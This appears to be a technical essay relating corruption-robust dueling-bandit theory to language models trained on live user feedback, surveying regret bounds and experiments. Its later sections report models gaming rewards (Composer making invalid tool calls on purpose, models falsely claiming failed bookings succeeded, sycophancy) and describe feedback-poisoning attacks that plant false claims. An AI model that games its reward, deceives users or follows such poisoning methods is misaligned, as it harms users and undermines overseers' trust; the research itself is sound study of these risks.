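Neural networks would be a much larger step beyond linear rewards than strongly concave utilities are. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* cites two extensions of contextual dueling bandits to neural networks, by Verma and colleagues (2025) and by Oh, Park and Paik. Both have regret guarantees, but the paper lists neither among the corruption-robust algorithms. For ordinary bandits, Ye and colleagues extended uncertainty weighting to nonlinear rewards in 2023. A similar extension for duels could use a network to learn the features and apply RCDB's weights to a linear reward on top of them. The error in the learned features would then count towards the corruption level C, and a proof would have to show that this error shrinks fast enough for the algorithm to tolerate false votes as well.

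## What the bounds imply for a language model trained on live preferences

A chatbot that asks its users which of two answers they prefer is close to a contextual dueling bandit. RCDB's guarantee therefore gives a rough idea of how much harm false votes can do to the model behind it. Training on live votes repeats three steps:

1. A user types a prompt, and the current model generates two answers.
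2. The user picks one of them.
3. The developer updates the model with the vote, usually as part of a batch, and the updated model answers the next prompts.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways to do the third step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the votes with the logistic link, then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep it close to the starting model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the language model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. In both cases, the ideal model produces an answer with probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(r/τ), where r is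 the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty.

| Contextual dueling bandit | Online fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Context | The prompt, with any earlier conversation |
| Arms | All the answers the model could give |
| Features | The model's internal representation of the prompt and answer |
| Duel | A user's choice between two answers |
| Regret | How far the answers shown fall short of the best possible ones |

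Training on a fixed dataset of preferences is a different problem with its own guarantees. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) both give such guarantees.

### Where the match is loose

RCDB's proof assumes that the features never change. With fixed features, a comparison can only become more familiar as votes accumulate, which is how the proof limits the influence of a false vote. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal representation, so a comparison that was familiar when the vote arrived may later become unfamiliar, and the vote could then have more influence than the proof allows. A developer could take the features from a frozen copy of the model, but these would describe new answers less well, and the resulting model error would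 reduce the algorithm's tolerance for false votes.

Batches matter less. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) proves a regret bound of order √T over T updates, for linear rewards and one new vote per update. With k votes per update, the bound shrinks by a factor of √k, so the average regret per update is of order 1/√(kT) and depends only on the total number of votes. This bound has no term for false votes. When some votes are false, a batch resembles the late labels of the previous section, because the learner shows every pair in the batch before it receives any results. RCDP-UCB's bound treats a missing label like a false one, so batches of 1,000 would add about as much to the bound as 1,000 false votes, however long the run.

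A language model also draws its answers at random, whereas RCDB searches for the pair with the highest score. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that random draws can provide enough exploration. Under its conditions, a method with no bonus for uncertainty has total regret below a fixed constant, however long it runs. The penalty for moving away from the starting model ensures that the policy keeps producing every answer that model could produce. The chance of a serious error in the reward estimate then falls exponentially with the number of rounds, which keeps the total regret bounded. That argument assumes that the true rewards can be learned from enough votes. If an adversary falsifies a fixed share of the votes, the error may never disappear.

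### Many raters, one reward

The bandit model assumes one true reward, but a chatbot learns from many users. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that gets a vote from each of M sources in every round. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from those of an ideal rater by a total of at most ω over K rounds. Their algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms, up to logarithmic factors.

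Suppose there are a million rounds and every source is off by one percentage point on average, so ω is 10,000. One source gives a bound of about 11,000, and five sources give about 10,450. The four million extra votes reduce the bound by only 5%, because they average out noise but not a bias that all the sources share. Shi and colleagues construct a problem where a learner that ignores the bias and pools all the votes with equal weight does much worse, with regret of order ω√K. Over a million rounds, an average deviation of a tenth of a percentage point is then enough to make regret proportional to K.

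The corruption model counts every difference between sources as an error, even when it is a difference in taste. Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. If users arrive at random, their votes look like those of a single rater who prefers short answers 60% of the time. A learner that always gives short answers has no regret, although 40% of its users would have preferred a long answer every time.

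Mixed tastes can produce preferences that no reward function can describe. If three equally large groups rank the answers X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two-thirds of the time. Although every vote is honest, RCDB's model can fit this cycle only by treating some votes as corrupted.

### From regret to the quality of the answers

Dividing RCDB's regret bound by T gives the average shortfall per prompt, which is of order

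(d/√T + dC/T)/κ.

The shortfall is the total for both answers, so the average for one answer is half as large. If the shortfall is 0.4, a typical answer is 0.2 below the best one, and the best one would beat it about 55% of the time.

This average describes the answers users see during training, but a developer usually cares about the final model. If the prompts come from a stable population, a copy of the learner saved at a random round has the same expected shortfall on new prompts as the average over the run, but the last copy has no such guarantee. A malicious group that controls 10,000 of a million votes could cast them all in the final 10,000 rounds, so a developer should test the last copy before releasing it.

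If a fixed share ε of the votes is false, then C = εT. The first term still shrinks as the run gets longer, but the second stays at dε/κ. The two terms are equal after 1/ε² votes, whatever d and κ are. With 1% false votes, that is 10,000 votes, after which more data hardly improves the guarantee.

A better proof would not remove this floor. The lower bound of Di and colleagues applies whenever C is at most T/d, so with ten features and up to 10% false votes, there is some problem on which every algorithm has an error of order dε/κ. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model, where regret can grow more slowly than K only if the average deviation of the sources shrinks towards zero.

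### One false vote in a hundred

The table applies the formula to ten features, a million votes and the logistic link. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and including them would make the bounds larger. The largest possible shortfall is 4B, because each of the two answers can be up to 2B worse than the best one.

| B | Shortfall from honest noise | Shortfall from 1% false votes | Largest possible shortfall | Share of false votes at which the corruption term alone reaches the maximum |
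|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 12 | 0.3% |

For B = 1, the bound is still informative. It guarantees that a typical answer is at most about 0.5 below the best one, which would beat it at most about 62% of the time. For B = 2, the best answer could win about 94% of the time. For B = 3, the bound is more than three times the worst possible gap, so it guarantees nothing. With a hundred million votes, the values in the second column would shrink to a tenth, but those in the third would stay the same. RCDB-S doesn't help, because its corruption term is larger by a factor of B.

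A real chatbot is probably closer to B = 3 than to B = 1. At B = 1 even the worst answer beats the best one 12% of the time, which seems too often for a dangerous answer against a helpful one. The number of features is probably also much larger than ten, since a large language model's internal representation has thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 features and B = 1, the bound becomes vacuous at about one false vote in 10,000. If most of those features hardly vary between answers, the effective number is smaller and the bound is tighter.

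The developer can reduce B by screening out very bad answers before users see them, because κ depends only on the pairs that the learner can show. Screening also removes the lopsided duels in which a false vote shifts the estimate most. But users never vote on the answers that were screened out, so their votes can't correct screening mistakes.

These worst-case figures are a poor guide to the effect of careless votes. Reversing 1% of the votes at random mainly affects lopsided pairs. For example, a win rate of 99.75% drops to 98.8%, so a reward difference of 6 looks like one of 4.4. A user who always picks the left-hand answer does even less harm if the site places the answers at random, because each such vote is then equivalent to a coin toss.

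An average can also hide serious harm. If 1% of prompts are about medicine doses and an attacker controls every vote on them, the answers to those prompts could be as bad as possible while the average shortfall for B = 1 rises by only 0.04. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) instead measures a policy by its average reward in the worst share α of its outcomes. In its bound, the corruption term grows like 1/α and the term for honest noise like 1/√α, so judging a policy by its worst 5% of outcomes multiplies the first by 20 and the second by about 4.5. With ten features and B = 1, the bound guarantees nothing once about 0.2% of votes are false, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary average. The outcomes in the paper's model vary for a fixed starting point, so the result would need some adaptation to cover rare prompts.

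### A user who reads both answers before voting

Someone who wants to mislead a chatbot can read both answers before voting for the worse one, which makes them a strong adversary. When C is unknown, the guarantees of WIWR, Versatile-DB and COBE hold only against weak adversaries, so they don't apply here, even though language models sample their answers at random. He and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee robustness to strong adversaries without knowing C unless it gives up near-optimal regret on honest votes.

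Honest users can have the same effect as an adversary, since the model of Cheng and colleagues also allows errors to depend on the two options shown. If users reliably prefer the longer answer to the better one, their votes are wrong on exactly the comparisons an adversary would want to corrupt.

A malicious user sees only their own conversations, so unlike the theoretical adversary, they don't know the learner's estimates or other people's votes. This makes it hard to save false votes for the rare duels that would correct an error. But users also write the prompts, so they can steer the learner towards unfamiliar comparisons. RCDB's regret bound still applies because it holds for any sequence of prompts. The guarantee for a randomly saved copy assumes that the prompts come from a stable population, so it doesn't cover this kind of steering.

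A developer who uses paid raters can also have several people judge the same comparison. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that does this and averages the results. If five raters judge each pair, one dishonest rater can't outvote the rest, but each comparison takes five votes instead of one. Ni and Lai study the case where comparisons can't be repeated and each outcome gets a single vote, which is closer to a live chat.

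### Trusting unfamiliar comparisons less

Ni and Lai extend RCDB, which gives less weight to unfamiliar comparisons, to multi-step tasks where the learner compares each outcome with a fixed reference. They tested the method on a small simulated problem with 6,000 rounds, 20 false votes and four kinds of attack. Its regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a method that gave every vote full weight and widened its margin of error to allow for the attack.

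A learner with no protection sometimes had even lower regret than the weighted one. Its margins of error were narrower, so it explored less, but they were no longer valid. With 80 false votes, the true reward fell outside them at some point in each of the ten runs. The results suggest that protection can add more regret than it prevents in a short run with few false votes.

The weights also reduce the influence of honest people with unusual requests. Suppose 500 honest users write in a language that nobody else uses, and their votes are the only ones that test a particular feature. The table shows how RCDB treats these users at different tolerance thresholds C̄, the number of false votes it allows for, with ten features, B = 1 and a million votes. The last column gives the bound on the average shortfall, omitting constants and logarithms.

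| Tolerance C̄ | Weight of the first vote | Votes on the feature before a vote gets full weight | What the 500 votes count for | Bound on the average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.01%) | 10% | 1,800 | 111 full votes | 0.10 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1% | 198,000 | 5.5 full votes | 0.19 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.1% | 20 million | 0.5 full votes | 1.05 |

If these users value the feature at 1, full weights would give an estimate of about 0.99 after 500 votes. With a tolerance of 1,000, the estimate is 0.54, because RCDB also pulls every estimate towards zero and the equivalent of 5.5 votes is too little to offset that. RCDB partly makes up for this by showing uncertain comparisons more often, but that requires more votes from the same small group.

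Chen and colleagues limit the influence of false votes in a different way. Both the RLHF and DPO versions of their method estimate a separate error for each vote and add a penalty of strength λ on each one. In ordinary training, a vote's weight in updating the reward estimate equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite result. Substituting their formula for the estimated error into the training objective shows that their method caps this weight at λ. With λ = 0.6, a vote for an answer that the model gave a 10% chance of winning has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.9, while a vote between evenly matched answers keeps its weight of 0.5.

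The cap depends on how surprising the vote is, whereas RCDB's weight depends only on the comparison. Honest votes on new subjects therefore keep their full influence as long as the model doesn't strongly favor either response. But false votes that arrive early also have full influence, and if they mislead the model, the cap limits the later honest votes that contradict them.

### Setting a tolerance without knowing the number of false votes

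The developer has to choose C̄ before training, and a high threshold weakens the guarantee even if every vote is honest. Measuring the share of false votes first would help, but it is difficult because honest raters also disagree with each other. Suppose the developer gives a sample of the comparisons to trusted raters and counts the disagreements. If one answer wins 60% of the time, two honest raters disagree 48% of the time, which hides a 1% share of false votes. Even when one answer wins 98.2% of the time, honest raters still disagree on about 3.5% of pairs. An audit can detect heavy fraud on lopsided pairs and rule out very high values of C̄, but it can't show whether to set C̄ for 0.1% or 1% false votes.

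Yang and colleagues also assume a limit on the attack in advance. Their defence raises the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on this limit, so the learner tests more answers before it drops them. They report that the defence has no effect when there is no attack. This presumably requires a limit of zero, since a developer who sets a higher limit as a precaution gets the extra exploration whether or not anyone attacks.

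### Paying for continued exploration

Robust algorithms keep testing options that look bad. A language model does the same whenever it samples an answer that looks bad, but the penalty τ determines how often that happens.

Suppose false votes have lowered an answer's estimated reward by 1. The policy then gives it about 37% of its former share relative to the other answers if τ = 1, but only about 0.005%, or 1/22,000, if τ = 0.1. In the second case, the answer could take most of a long run to recover through honest votes, as with X under RUCB. If many similar answers share the feature, votes on those answers can help correct the error, but only if the false votes haven't lowered their rewards too.

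*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* shows that if all rewards lie between −B and B, an answer's probability never falls below e^(−2B/τ) times its probability under the starting model. For B = 2, this factor is about 1/55 with τ = 1, but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with τ = 0.1. Sampling alone therefore explores enough only if the penalty is fairly strong (large τ), but a strong penalty also keeps the model from moving far towards the answers users prefer.

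A developer who wants a weaker penalty can add a bonus for uncertainty, as RCDB does. RCDB compares all possible pairs, which is impossible for text, but the model could generate several candidates and show the pair with the highest score. With a thousand features, each score takes on the order of a million operations, much less computation than generating the answers.

The larger drawback is that users sometimes get an answer the model rates lower, which may be unacceptable on a sensitive subject. The developer could restrict the extra exploration to paid raters, but the model would then learn the raters' tastes instead of its users'. An exploration bonus also directs votes to the least familiar comparisons, where a single false vote has the most influence, so adding one without RCDB's weights could make a chatbot more vulnerable to false votes.

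## Evidence from models trained on bad feedback

The bounds limit the harm that false votes can do in the worst case. One public incident and a few experiments show what bad feedback has done to actual language models, but none fully matches the theory's setting, where a learner keeps improving on new comparisons that an adversary sometimes falsifies. In some cases the model learns from new feedback as it arrives, but nobody knows how much of that feedback is bad. Other studies control the bad feedback exactly but train only once, on a fixed dataset.

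Much of the feedback also consists of ratings, and a thumbs-up on one answer doesn't compare it with another. The closest guarantees for ratings are therefore those for ordinary linear bandits, such as the bound of He and colleagues, rather than RCDB's.

### An update that its first users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later.

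OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

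This is OpenAI's review of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the ratings. OpenAI also doesn't say what share of the labels were bad. The idea of corrupted feedback fits the case poorly, because users who enjoyed the flattery rated it honestly. Their ratings count as corrupted only if the true reward ranks a flattering answer below a franker one.

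Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These results and most of the offline evaluations were good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the user data. In the theory's terms, the user test measured regret with respect to the corrupted preferences, because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new training signal.

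### Live loops with other safeguards

Meta runs a loop that looks more like a dueling bandit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta samples conversations with the deployed model, has annotators rank pairs of answers, fits reward models with the logistic link and trains the next version on the results. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long tests.

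The comparisons come mainly from trained annotators. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, but found the reaction data noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two of these models, to select training examples, and Nie and colleagues call using such models in reinforcement learning an open question. Meta filters out pairs of answers that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour these surface features, an error that honest raters share.

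The engagement gains don't measure robustness, because nobody deliberately added false labels. Meta also optimises engagement, so a model that was worse for users but kept them on longer would not register as a loss in the tests.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on real users' interactions. It originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Cursor found that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately, because discarded examples couldn't lower its reward. RCDP-UCB's guarantee covers missing labels only if chance or an adversary delays them, but here the learner's own outputs determined which labels arrived.

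A reward signal can also improve results with live users while being open to gaming. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions to a chatbot's answers as its reward. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), this improved results with live users but also brought pressure towards reward hacking, which the developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

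### Two users in a hundred

The clearest experiment with a repeated training loop comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), which retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over many rounds. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also decided whether a user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from ratings of single answers.

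One study used four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings. In one, a user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. In another, a user who is tempted to do something harmful talks to the model as if to a therapist. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model became harmful within a few rounds of training, even though it had first been trained to be safe. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful.

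Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. When 2% of users were easy to influence, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations with them, but it behaved appropriately with the other 98%. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

RCDB's guarantee would hardly reflect this, because it limits only the average shortfall. With B = 1, if the 2% got the worst possible answers and everyone else got the best, that average would be just 0.08 out of a possible 4. The overall share of bad feedback is also misleading here, because a contextual learner looks for the best answer for each kind of user instead of averaging the bad ratings with the good ones. In conversations with the 2%, nearly all the feedback is bad, so there is no honest majority to correct it.

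The safeguards helped only in part. Filling up to 75% of each round's training data with standard safety data made little difference. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking instead. In bandit terms, the filter removed an arm, and the learner moved to the arm with the next-best ratings.

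These results all depend on a language model's simulation of how users would vote. Williams and colleagues tested no real users, because repeated deployment would be costly and could raise ethical problems. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real people give feedback of this kind.

### A user who plants a false claim

An ordinary user can also corrupt feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. The prompts sometimes lead the model to produce a false claim, and the attacker gives those answers good ratings. This attacker resembles a strong adversary that also chooses the prompts.

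Hillel and colleagues simulated such a user's logs, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B on the mixture once with KTO, so the experiment did not include repeated rounds of feedback and training. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. The table shows how often it chose the false one.

| False content | Poisoned ratings | Ordinary ratings | Before training | After training |
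|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

Results on open-ended questions were more mixed. With 10% poisoned ratings, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions to coding tasks. But it kept its original answers about invented facts and false news in all the standard settings, even with 40% poisoned ratings. Only a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 changed those answers, and the false claim appeared in 16% of them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to plant a new fact.

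The last row of the table shows that 10,000 ordinary ratings barely weakened the effect of 100 poisoned ones. RCDB's bound on the average shortfall would shrink with so much extra data, but the test covers only the attacker's subject. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the attack because it concerns other subjects. RCDB's linear model behaves the same way, since votes on one feature do little to correct the estimate for another.

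RCDB's weights would reduce the effect but not prevent it. Suppose an attacker casts exactly as many false votes as RCDB is set to tolerate, all on one comparison that nobody else has tested. With ten features and B = 1, these votes count for about 12 full votes, whether the attacker casts 100 or 10,000. If nobody casts an honest vote on that comparison, RCDB predicts that the false answer would win about 85% of the time.

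Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack with DPO, which learns from comparisons. They report 11% for forced choices, though it is unclear whether this is a rate or an increase, and 5% for open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. The study's evidence is therefore weakest for the kind of feedback a dueling bandit uses.

### Random flips in fixed datasets

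Researchers who flip labels in an existing dataset know which labels are false, so they can measure how much damage those labels do. But the model never influences which comparison it sees next, so these offline experiments can't show whether continued exploration would repair the damage.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers, after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. Wu used DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion. The average margin between the preferred and the rejected answer halved at 16% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Under the 1 − 2q rule for random flips, the margin should halve at 25% for a closely matched pair and sooner for a lopsided one.

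Low levels of corruption hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranked correctly. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Wu could detect this level of corruption with statistical tests, but the tests required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. A developer who relied on accuracy to set RCDB's tolerance threshold would see almost no difference between clean data and data with 10% false labels.

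Wu also used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. When 50% of the labels were swapped, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones under the clean reward model. The corrupted model's scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were improving.

In another part of the study, 50 people compared chatbot answers, and Wu then asked them to justify their choices. On some trials the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. This makes a rater's written justification a poor check on a vote, though it doesn't show that the original votes were wrong. Their votes also matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. With so much honest disagreement, it is hard to say which labels should be counted as false when measuring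 C.

### Flips aimed at particular pairs

Random flips are a mild test because they leave the better answer ahead, as the simulations with Versatile-DB showed. Wu compared random flips with swapping a deliberately chosen 30% of the labels. When he swapped the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% it reversed when half the labels were swapped at random. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the largest margins reversed only 23%.

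This seems to contradict the theory, in which a false vote on a lopsided pair shifts the estimate most. The discrepancy arises partly because a false vote on a lopsided pair shrinks a large reward difference but rarely changes its sign, while a close pair reverses easily. Wu counts all reversals equally, but regret barely increases when a model picks the slightly worse of two similar answers. This doesn't fully explain the result, because swapping the close pairs also nearly wiped out the margins. His reward models are neural networks trained on whole bands of swapped pairs, which the linear calculation doesn't describe.

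*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests an attack that flips the labels of pairs whose answers have very different features. Its main tests train a simple policy on fixed text embeddings, rather than a full language model, using 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels flipped. In a log-linear policy, a flip changes the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how far apart the two answers' features are. The defence can therefore identify the pairs that could do the most damage before training starts. It removes them without using their labels, which RCDB's weights also ignore.

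When the attack flipped the highest-impact pairs, removing such pairs cut the distance to a policy trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. The defence probably works best in this case, because it removes as many pairs as the attack flips and appears to choose them by the same ranking. Against an attack that steered the policy towards a chosen target, the best version of the defence reduced the distance by only 9% compared with a simple penalty on large changes. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack, much as RCDB's protection against corruption adds regret when no votes are corrupted.

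### Down-weighting suspect labels

Two studies from 2026 train language models with a weight on each label. Neither uses a bandit algorithm, and both flip labels at random in fixed data. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. The table shows its win rates on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, next to the share of each gap that should in theory remain after random flips.

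| Labels flipped | Share of each gap left in theory | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 56.2% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| 30% | 40% | 42.1% | 51.3% |

TUR-DPO leads by 4 points with clean labels and by 9 points when 30% of the labels are flipped. Some of its advantage is therefore unrelated to false labels, but the larger lead with flipped labels suggests that the weights help against noise.

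*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, with three runs for each percentage of flipped labels. Its method uses the model's margins to find labels that look wrong and gives them less weight. The resulting models won against ordinary DPO trained on clean labels 53.4% of the time with 10% of labels flipped, 53.7% with 20% and 55.1% with 30%.

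Removing false labels is unlikely to explain that pattern, since a perfect filter would only restore the clean dataset. The weighting may help in some other way, for example by limiting how much the model changes, or the differences may be noise. At least half of the labels the method flagged were honest, which is the drawback of judging a label by how surprising it is.

### No test of the robust algorithms on a language model

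The main gap between theory and practice is that, as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of RCDB, WIWR, Versatile-DB or any other corruption-robust dueling algorithm on a real language model. The reported experiments for these algorithms, and for Ni and Lai's uncertainty-weighted method, use simulated votes or small artificial problems. TUR-DPO comes closest, but it has no exploration rule and no adversary.

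The experiment looks feasible. A researcher could take a small open model, generate pairs of answers, and retrain it in batches on votes from a simulated population, as Williams and colleagues did with ratings. Two copies of the model would be trained the same way, except that only one would use RCDB's weights on the votes. The features would come from a frozen copy of the starting model, to match the proof's assumption as closely as possible. An attacker would see both answers before voting and would concentrate its votes on one subject. The researcher would need to measure separately the answers on that subject and the answers given to an honest minority whose unusual requests get the same low weights.
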